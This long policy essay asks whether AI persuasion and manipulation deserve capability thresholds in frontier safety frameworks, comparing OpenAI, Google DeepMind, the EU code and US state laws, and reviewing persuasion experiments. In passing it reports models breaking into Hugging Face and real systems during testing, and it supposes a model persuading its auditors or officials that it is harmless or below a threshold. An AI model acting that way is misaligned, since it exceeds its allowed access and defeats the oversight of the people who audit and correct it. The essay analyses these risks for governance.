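The social remedies matter most here because they apply whichever model wrote the message. A social network can remove fake accounts, and election law can require campaigns to disclose who paid for an advertisement. Provenance standards such as C2PA's can help with images but do less for plain text, which anyone can copy without its record of origin. Even an accurate label doesn't necessarily make an argument less convincing. OpenAI is right that it can't solve the problem alone, but that isn't a reason to do less before releasing a model.

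### No level at which release must stop

Usage policies don't cover a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. The Model Spec partly fills this gap, for example by prohibiting the model from pursuing an agenda of its own. But this is a goal for training, and the trained model may not fully follow the Spec.

The policies also don't define when a model is too persuasive to release. Defenders can answer that stopping a release matters most when a single misuse could cause a disaster before anyone can react. If a harmful campaign needs thousands of messages over several weeks, the company has time to suspend accounts, impose stricter limits or withdraw the model. That answer is reasonable for the models OpenAI rated in 2024 and early 2025, which it judged no more persuasive than top human writers. It would be much less reassuring for a model at the 2023 framework's Critical level,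 which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, because such a model might need to talk to only a few officials.

OpenAI could make its usage policies depend on test results. For instance, it could require prior approval for all political writing through the API once a model's messages changed significantly more minds than professional campaigners' messages did. But it would have to test how persuasive each new model was and decide in advance what result would trigger the restriction, much as it does for biology and hacking.

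## The case for a capability threshold on persuasion

Supporters of a persuasion threshold want to require developers to test their models for persuasive ability. A threshold forces the developer to test a model while it can still hold the model back, and the tests can reveal a jump in ability before anyone has misused it. A threshold also puts duties on the developer, whereas a usage policy mostly puts them on customers. A developer that has to report on persuasion has a reason to get better at measuring it, while one that has dropped the category can put off that work for years.

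The argument is about how a company would find out if a later model were harmful, and someone can accept it while still thinking that GPT-4o was harmless.

### Why monitoring needs a capability test

OpenAI deals with persuasion largely by monitoring how people use its models. But how closely a company monitors a model depends on what it thinks the model can do, and it may be wrong. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

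That was a failure to monitor a model inside the company, whereas OpenAI does monitor its customers. It could still make a similar mistake about persuasion. If investigators assume that a model writes about as well as a decent speechwriter, they will look for campaigns that send out a lot of ordinary writing. But a model that could persuade people in one long conversation might do harm through accounts that look unremarkable. Testing persuasion before release would give investigators a better idea of what to look for.

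*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a good reply in discussing biology and hacking. It argues that misuse of a model behind an API is relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably happen first, people will notice, and the developer can withdraw the model. If this is true of those risks, it should be at least as true of propaganda, which usually takes many messages to do much harm.

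The reply depends on somebody noticing, though. A hacked company often finds out eventually, but a voter who changed his mind because of a chatbot looks like any other voter, and he may not know the cause himself. Small-scale persuasion could therefore go on for some time without giving any warning.

### Zvi's objection to the 2025 removal

Zvi gave his full objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the first framework, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it. He disliked several of the 2025 changes, but the removal of persuasion was the one he was "definitely not okay with".

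He concedes that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, and he is happy for other teams at OpenAI to handle those at the old Medium level. He objects to treating the top of the scale the same way. A model at the old Critical level could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and he doesn't think society could cope with that even if it prepared in advance. Labels on AI content would hardly help. He thinks even a High model poses too serious a problem for OpenAI to pass to others.

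OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, so Zvi had to guess. The only technical reason he could find was the rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees why a framework for catastrophes would leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but he argues that persuasion can stop people from wanting to deal with them.

Suppose a popular chatbot convinces millions of users, including some of the officials who regulate it, that complaints about the chatbot are a smear campaign by its maker's competitors. They could still switch it off but would no longer see a reason to. Zvi thinks this kind of problem could begin well below the Critical level. A model at that level could presumably also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it hadn't reached it.

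This is the strongest part of his case, because a biological weapon can't persuade doctors not to treat its victims. But the evidence that any model could have such an effect is weak. In OpenAI's voice study, GPT-4o's influence had almost disappeared after a week. People also talk to friends, read other sources and hear from the other side, which may have an equally good model. Perhaps no level of intelligence would be enough to convince almost anyone of almost anything.

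Zvi replies that a company should track risks long before they become problems. That is a good reason to keep testing, which costs little compared with training a model. But a threshold can also require a company to hold back a useful model, and his argument is a weaker reason for doing that.

Zvi also connects persuasion with the "unknown unknowns" category, which OpenAI dropped at the same time. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once it learns of a new danger. Zvi thinks the company should treat unforeseen dangers as a threat from the start, and that defending only against moves it can describe in detail is bound to fail. People who first want a traceable path to the harm will find persuasion too vague.

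Zvi put OpenAI's explanation to o3, the company's own model. Its response called the explanation "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. This is weak evidence, since chatbots' answers often match the views of whoever is asking.

A threshold covering only manipulation and deception might satisfy both sides, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal but still expresses some concern about those two risks.

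### How far a threshold binds the developer

OpenAI's rules for users prohibit a political consultant from using ChatGPT to send 50,000 campaign texts. A persuasion threshold would also restrict OpenAI itself, by prohibiting it from releasing a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards.

That matters only if the company takes its rules seriously. Miranda Bogen, one of the critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn, said that "voluntary commitments only go so far", pointing out that some developers had published safety reports months late or not at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is blunter, noting that OpenAI ignored an earlier promise to have independent auditors check its scorecards. It also says the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk doesn't specify how much assurance is enough, and it advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership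 wants.

All of this applies to the hacking threshold and would apply to a persuasion threshold too. But OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 when it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, so a voluntary threshold can have some effect.

A threshold also makes it easier to see when a developer weakens its commitments. Journalists and researchers could object in April 2025 because OpenAI had removed a category from a public document. If the company halved the number of people investigating influence operations, outsiders might never hear about it.

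### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a third version of its own framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

The latest wording comes from Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if its manipulative capabilities are sufficient to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

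Google's level is narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion category. A model that was very good at convincing people to do something low-stakes, such as taking their shoes off indoors, wouldn't qualify. The consultant's 50,000 texts might not count either, since the voters would read them without interacting with the model. Google also treats the level as a misuse risk, meaning that someone uses the model to manipulate people. It deals separately with models that might undermine human control on their own initiative.

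The definition gives no figure for how many people must change their minds, or by how much. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, similarly criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" and "severe" harm differ in practice in its biology thresholds.

#### What Google has to do

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It assesses a later version if that version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It also sets an alert threshold meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faulted OpenAI for not mentioning a safety buffer of this kind.

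When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. If the model is far from the level and the risk is acceptable, Google can respond by changing the alert threshold.

A model needs safeguards once it reaches the level itself. Google's examples include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. The company must test the safeguards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to agree before Google releases the model.

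OpenAI already uses some of these measures against manipulation, but Google would have to show before release that they were good enough.

Google can get around this in several ways. It can judge that releasing its model adds less risk if another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Deployment safeguards are required only for release outside the company. Google may also skip the assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges the risk acceptable. That last exception is a concern for a very manipulative model, which could manipulate the testers. The GovAI reviewer, who likes the new version overall, adds that Google doesn't specify when it will bring in outside experts or who can block a release.

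#### Manipulation beside hacking and biology

Google recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach its manipulation, hacking or CBRN levels. It calls this standard Security Level 2+, which builds on a baseline developed by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

Google's reasons differ, however. It points out that some CBRN weapons are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could do great damage. For manipulation, it argues against security measures that would hold back innovation, because the harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself.

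Supporters of usage policies make the same two points. Google accepts both but still has a threshold, and uses the points only to decide how much security the threshold should require. So the slowness of the harm doesn't settle whether to have a threshold.

Google's manipulation level is less developed than its CBRN levels, which include an additional, lower one for significant but not severe harm. Google calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that the manipulation level may change substantially.

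### Testing manipulation on 10,000 people

In September 2025, Axios asked Google DeepMind what it was doing about manipulation. The company said it had developed a new suite of evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned participants to a group without AI, a group whose model had explicit instructions to manipulate them, or a group whose model steered them without such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on what they now believed, and explained the experiment to them.

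Some participants made simulated investments, which let the researchers see whether a model could change what people did with money. In the health studies, the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred.

The researchers measured efficacy, which is whether the model changes people's minds, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics, as counted in the transcripts. A model that convinces an investor with accurate figures could score high on efficacy and low on propensity. A model that tries to frighten him with an invented crash would score high on propensity even if he ignored it. OpenAI's 2024 persuasion tests didn't distinguish between efficacy and propensity.

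The models used manipulative tactics most often when instructed to. They were least effective on health topics, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. King gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how worrying these results are.

The finding that success in one situation doesn't carry over to others supports Google's case for testing specific high-stakes situations, and it counts against a single rating for persuasion like the one OpenAI used in 2023. But it also makes a reassuring result less useful, because a model that fails to sell people bad supplements might still persuade a lonely widower or an undecided voter.

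Google can't test everything, partly for ethical reasons. A biology tester can ask a model dangerous questions without hurting anybody, but a realistic test of manipulation might leave a participant with a false belief about something important. King writes that Google is looking for an ethical way to study deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. It also plans to test audio, video, images and models that act on their own. She cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

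#### Whether a Gemini model has reached the level

Google bases its manipulation tests of Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the framework's four risk areas, alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and AI research.

King doesn't report that any Gemini model has reached the manipulation level or its alert threshold. That is only weak evidence that none has, because her article is about the method, not the ratings of particular models.

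Hacking is a clearer example of how the alert works. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the level itself, according to ConductAtlas's published extract from Google's model card. Google responded by continuing its safeguards in that area.

### Does a threshold improve the tests?

Comparing OpenAI with Google appears to support the view that a threshold encourages better measurement. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion soon after expressing doubts about its persuasion tests. Google introduced a threshold, then published nine studies and all the materials other researchers need to run their own.

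But Google already had its new tests when it announced the threshold, so the research may have led to the threshold rather than resulted from it. OpenAI has promised to keep studying persuasion and may know more than it has published.

A threshold can also give a company a reason to test less rigorously, so the incentive isn't as simple as supporters of a threshold tend to assume. If a high score would delay a valuable release, the company will be tempted to choose tests on which its models score low. This is also true of biology and hacking, and it is an argument for letting outsiders run some of the tests.

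A threshold is more reliable at producing a regular public result. Between August 2024 and February 2025, anyone could see that OpenAI's persuasion rating had stayed at Medium and could criticise the tests behind it. There has been no rating since then.

### Manipulation in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories to the code's safety chapter must always assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

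The code describes manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. This description is broader than Google's level and could well cover the consultant's personalised texts.

Signatories to the code have to write a safety framework, evaluate their models for each of the four listed risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Because manipulation is one of the four risks, this is very close to requiring a capability threshold for it.

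OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, according to CIO Dive. Yet its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets the code, sets no tiers for manipulation. The section on manipulation still includes the words "This risk tier is subject to further research". The rest of that sentence, about possible substantial changes, matches Google's note on its own level almost word for word, but Google does define its level.

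This is hard to reconcile with the code's text. OpenAI could argue that nobody can yet define a sensible tier, and that monitoring after release does more good than an arbitrary number. Google's definition is vague enough to give that argument some support. It is up to the AI Office to decide whether this is an acceptable reading of the code.

OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that judgment. Readers can get some idea from the tiers of what would count as too much risk for hacking, but not for manipulation.

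OpenAI's mention of manipulation is also outside the Preparedness Framework, which the company still treats as its central document. The GovAI reviewer notes that Anthropic has also published a separate framework for legal compliance, while Google appears to have kept everything in one document. Google's manipulation level is therefore part of its main safety policy.

The code's list appears elsewhere too. A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) hosted by METR names the same four primary risks.

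### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

American state law covers manipulation much less. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

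This list doesn't include a stolen election, however much damage it does. Persuasion could still be covered as a means to a harm that is listed. The serious crimes include theft by false pretences, so a model that, acting on its own, defrauded investors of $2 billion might qualify. If it took $200 each from ten million people, lawyers would have to argue about whether the thefts counted as a single incident.

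Like California's SB 53, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not list manipulating public opinion as a route to harm. It covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

A developer would have a legal reason to set a manipulation threshold if it had signed the EU code, but not if it followed only these state laws.

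### Developers' frameworks compared

Zvi was largely right when he complained in May 2025 that other developers' frameworks left out persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned highly persuasive models by then, but only to explain that the company didn't understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it.

The table shows Google's and OpenAI's frameworks and the 2025 editions from five other developers. Those 2025 editions indicate what the companies chose to cover before the EU code took full effect, and some companies have since added to them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the code's safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation.

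| Framework | Persuasion or manipulation | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Threshold, labelled exploratory | Threshold | Threshold, plus a lower level for significant harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | None | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Mention only | Three tiers | Three tiers |
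| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Mention only | Mention only | Thresholds |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | None | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None | Limit on harmful answers | Limit on harmful answers |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | None | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None | Threshold | Threshold |

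## Whether persuasion meets the tests applied to cyber and biology

OpenAI has five criteria for tracking a capability, and it never said which of them persuasion had failed. The criteria apply to a particular risk, so the answer depends partly on the harm being considered, such as an influence campaign swinging a national election or a model talking a single official into a disastrous decision. The answer also depends on how strictly the criteria are read, and a reading strict enough to exclude persuasion may also exclude hacking or biology, both of which OpenAI tracks.

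### Plausible

The first criterion requires only an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm. For example, a model might help an extremist party narrowly win an election, and the party might then start a war. A model might also pose as a researcher and convince a health ministry official to send a dangerous virus to a fake laboratory, whose owner releases it.

Both stories are coherent, but if a coherent story is enough, this criterion excludes almost nothing. A model that was good at planning campaign budgets, for example, could also help the extremist party win.

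The paths for biology and hacking are more direct. A terrorist who gets help from a model wants the deaths and carries out most of the steps himself. In the election story, voters, rival parties, courts and generals all make decisions after the model has done its part, and any of them could prevent the war. The official's story has fewer steps, but the deaths come from a virus. OpenAI could reply that its biology category already covers the worst part, but that category doesn't quite fit, because its thresholds concern help with making a weapon and the model in the story only obtains one.

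Persuasion passes this criterion as OpenAI wrote it, but the length of the path causes trouble under the others.

### Measurable

Under the second criterion, OpenAI must be able to test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A test that measured persuasion accurately could still fail this criterion if high scores were a poor guide to the risk of severe harm.

#### How far a conversation moves people

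Researchers have measured persuasion far more thoroughly since OpenAI began to doubt its own tests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, testing 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chat, averaging nine minutes, with a model instructed to persuade them. A control group had no such conversation.

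A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. From o1 onwards, OpenAI's tests with human judges used only single texts, so they would not have measured the added effect of conversation.

The most effective strategy was telling models to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which OpenAI's rules treat as especially dangerous, added less than half a point. In another experiment, GPT-4's targeted political messages were similarly not necessarily more effective than good generic ones, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to October 2025.

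Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. But the 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the two seem to have differed only in the later stages of training. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion less than three weeks after the date of the March version. Its framework covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but only in the categories it tracks.

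The researchers also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. In an earlier paper, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Singla and colleagues trained small models to beat much larger ones at tasks such as rewriting company tweets to get more likes.

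Testers who only try a model as supplied could therefore underestimate what a determined campaign could do with it. The same is true of hacking, where OpenAI addresses the problem by testing the model with its best supporting software.

#### Models against skilled persuaders

Many earlier studies found models roughly as persuasive as people. Noels and colleagues report that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. In live debates, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent, and better when it had some personal information about the other person.

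Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set up a much harder contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for in the first three experiments, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

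The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions compared with a chat about a non-political subject. The figures for coached debaters come from a separate estimate.

| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
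| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results didn't improve significantly. None of the debaters, tournament winners or ordinary workers had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

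The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

The experiment was a little unfair to the humans, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers as a real campaign team would. But a framework that covers cheap mass persuasion should probably count speed as part of the capability, since nobody running a campaign would slow the model down.

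Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

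The last of the 2026 experiments tested behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion survey, although it is easy to persuade someone to give away a few pence.

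#### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again in September 2026, after a longer gap of five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation test, about four and a half months after the first, found no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

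These effects last longer than the one in OpenAI's voice study of GPT-4o, which had almost vanished after a week. But OpenAI asked about party preference, and people may return to their party more readily than to their old view on a policy.

Regular contact with a chatbot might make the effect last, but there is little evidence either way. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations and survey answers from 770 Italians who talked to the same model once a week for four weeks. Everyone talked to a model and reported their own change of opinion, so the data can't show how much their opinions would have changed anyway. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, which suggests that a campaign would also have trouble getting people to come back.

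#### From an average shift to a country-wide change agent

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a High rating for persuasion meant that a model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". A 13-point shift after a 14-minute chat is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model is that persuasive.

The same average shift could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people changing their minds completely. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who started out opposed to a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. But the debaters had picked positions they thought they could argue well, and people are usually more attached to a party or a religion than to a view on one policy.

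The experiments also provided an audience, which anyone trying to persuade people outside an experiment has to attract and keep. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how strongly it affects each of them. If a campaign's model is twice as persuasive as its rival's but reaches a tenth as many people, the campaign will have a fifth of the rival's total effect.

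Automated tests resemble the harm even less. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which one model tries to change the vote of another model playing a citizen. Nearly every model succeeded more than half the time. But the simulated citizen has no job, family or party to lose, so little is at stake in its vote, as with a like on a company's tweet.

#### The same gap in hacking and biology

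A capture-the-flag challenge is also very different from a catastrophe, though for hacking, real incidents supply some of the missing evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. These cases show that models can use their hacking skills outside an exercise, but not that a model could kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even in hacking, then, the tests are a better guide to break-ins than to severe harm.

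Persuasion is easier to measure than biological risk in one respect, because researchers can observe the actual effect on a person, such as a changed opinion or a donation. Biology testers mostly have to rely on questions. They can check whether a model knows how to fix a laboratory procedure, but they can't let a novice make a weapon to find out whether the model's answer was enough.

A terrorist with a working pathogen is close to causing severe harm, whereas a campaign that has changed one voter's mind must still persuade many more and win the election, and severe harm follows only if the new government does something terrible. Persuasion tests are therefore accurate but don't meet the criterion, which requires them to track severe harm closely.

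### What the 2026 results would have done to the old rating

OpenAI kept o1's persuasion rating at Medium partly because the model didn't outperform top human writers. OpenAI no longer rates persuasion, but if it did, it would find that reason much harder to give today.

The 2023 scale covered conversations as well as articles, so it would be odd to leave out live chat, the format in which models do best. OpenAI could point out that the 2026 contest, a live chat, tested models against debaters and canvassers rather than writers. A good columnist with a week to polish an article might still beat a model's article.

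The results also don't prove that any model deserved a High rating, because none of the experiments measured influence across a country. The reasonable rating might have been a precautionary High, like the one OpenAI gave its models for biology in 2025. A Medium rating would have needed a new justification, such as the difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. That difficulty depends on audiences and could change even if the model stayed the same.

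If OpenAI had rated the model High, it would have had to show before release that refusals and monitoring brought the rating back down to Medium, even though the model was already out-arguing world champions.

### Severe

The third criterion requires a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe. Propaganda has contributed to mass killing. In 1994, a Rwandan radio station urged listeners to attack Tutsis, though scholars disagree about how many deaths the broadcasts caused. It is less clear how much a persuasive model could add to such violence.

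#### An illustrative election

Suppose 30 million people vote in an election, and an extremist party expects to lose to its rival by two percentage points, or 600,000 votes. To win, it has to get just over 300,000 of the rival's voters to switch. The party uses a model as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, which shifted opinions by 12.9 points on average.

The calculation needs a way to turn opinions into votes. A generous assumption is that 12.9 of every 100 people who have the conversation switch to the party. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because the rival loses one and the party gains one. So:

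change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × share who switch × share of the effect left on election day

The table uses the experiments' decay figures, with about 40% of the effect left after a month and 15% after five to ten months. The electorate size, margin and audience size are invented.

| Voters who have the conversation | Day before the vote | A month before | Five to ten months before |
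|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 7.7 points | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |

The party wins in three of the nine cases, all of which require a huge audience. To reach 10% of voters the day before the election, the party would have to get three million people to discuss politics with a chatbot for about 14 minutes each. At the £12 an hour the researchers paid their participants, this would cost at least £8.4 million, and paying voters for this might well be illegal.

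The assumption about votes matters just as much. People's views of candidates have shifted in some experiments. In one that Noels and colleagues describe, nearly 20% of Donald Trump's supporters became less supportive after talking to a model, but they would not necessarily have voted for his opponent. If only a tenth of the shift in opinion turned into votes, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large and the party would lose in all nine cases. The rival could also use a model.

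*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) similarly concluded that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial threat to democratic societies at the time, because it was hard to get enough people talking to them. It also concluded that the risk would probably grow as more people used chatbots.

A company whose chatbot already has tens of millions of users in the country could reach the 30% row without advertising. If it slanted the chatbot's political answers, it might have more influence than any customer who misused the model, and usage policies written for customers wouldn't prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that power could go to whoever builds and controls the most persuasive systems.

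Even then, the winner would have to do something catastrophic that the loser wouldn't have done.

#### A single official

Averages are of little use for the second scenario, because the model needs only one person to comply. Suppose it contacts 1,000 officials who could each release a dangerous virus, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of falling for the story. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

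Nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. An experiment with a few thousand people and a £1 donation can't measure it, and no ethics board would approve a realistic test. Officials also have colleagues, rules and time to check a stranger's identity, and an official who caught the model could warn the others.

The official might also work for an AI developer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention in the introduction to their 2026 paper that a model with bad aims could influence the people who audit it. This is probably the most direct way persuasion could lead to severe harm, since the model would have to convince only a few people, and it already talks to them. OpenAI covers part of this risk in its Research Category for models that undermine their safeguards.

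#### Severity in the other categories

Biological risk easily meets the test at the Critical level, where an attack could kill millions. It is less clear whether the High level does, because that level includes known chemical weapons, and an amateur's attack with one of them would probably kill far fewer than thousands of people.

No publicly known cyberattack has killed thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI's case for including hacking relies more on what might happen if somebody used a model to hack military or industrial systems. That is reasonable, since the framework is meant to prepare for harms that haven't happened yet. But if an unprecedented scenario is enough to include hacking, the scenarios about the election and the official should qualify persuasion too.

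### Net new

The argument that mass persuasion by AI is new since 2021 is based on the cost and supply of labour. In 2021, a small extremist group could not have hired a thousand champion debaters. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages. A model costs very little to run for the same time and can talk to thousands of people at once.

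The argument against persuasion meeting these tests is that the outcome would be a changed election, which campaigns have long been able to achieve. Finding an audience also uses up much of the money the model saves. Including this expense, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 300,000 voters would cost $14 million to $22 million instead of $30 million. The saving would be useful to a party, but it wouldn't let a poor group do what previously required a rich one.

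Hacking and biology would also fail this test if only the outcome counted, since governments had biological weapons programmes and sophisticated hackers long before 2021. They pass because a model could give similar abilities to people who lack the training.

The same reasoning doesn't work as well for persuasion, because a novice with a persuasive model still needs an audience, unlike a novice with a working pathogen. Governments, big political parties and others who already have a large audience could often have run an effective campaign without AI, while those without one still can't do much with AI. The main exceptions are chatbot companies, whose audience is new, and attempts to persuade a few officials, which don't require a large audience.

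Persuasion's claim to be net new is therefore doubtful, though it is getting stronger as more people talk to chatbots about politics.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

The fifth criterion is easier to apply to persuasion than it first appears, because the September 2026 follow-up suggests that most of the effect of one conversation wears off even if nobody corrects it. This counts against Zvi's fear that persuaded people might never want to undo the harm, at least for people who talked to the model only once or a few times.

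But an election takes place on a particular day, so voters who change their minds back in the following months have still chosen a government that may stay in office for years. If it starts a war, the harm is immediate and the deaths are irreversible.

So whether persuasion meets the criterion depends on which outcome is considered. A false belief or a slow loss of trust in the news probably wouldn't meet it, but a war would. The same is true of hacking, because a company can often restore its files from a backup, while a collapse of the power grid is immediate. OpenAI judges hacking by its worst plausible outcome, and persuasion would also meet the criterion if OpenAI judged it that way.

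### The criterion persuasion most plausibly fails

The table gives one strict reading of the criteria, with AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third Tracked Category, included for comparison.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Hacking | Biology | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measurable | Fail | Mostly pass | Doubtful | Fail |
| Severe | Pass, by a long path | Pass, without precedent | Pass | Pass, through other capabilities |
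| Net new | Doubtful | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Persuasion most plausibly fails the test of measurability. Researchers can measure quite precisely how much a model persuades people in a conversation, but the risk of a catastrophe depends mainly on who listens, when, and what other people do next, which no test before release can show.

The other criterion that might exclude persuasion is severity, which the footnote in OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion points to. But a reading strict enough to exclude persuasion would probably exclude hacking too.

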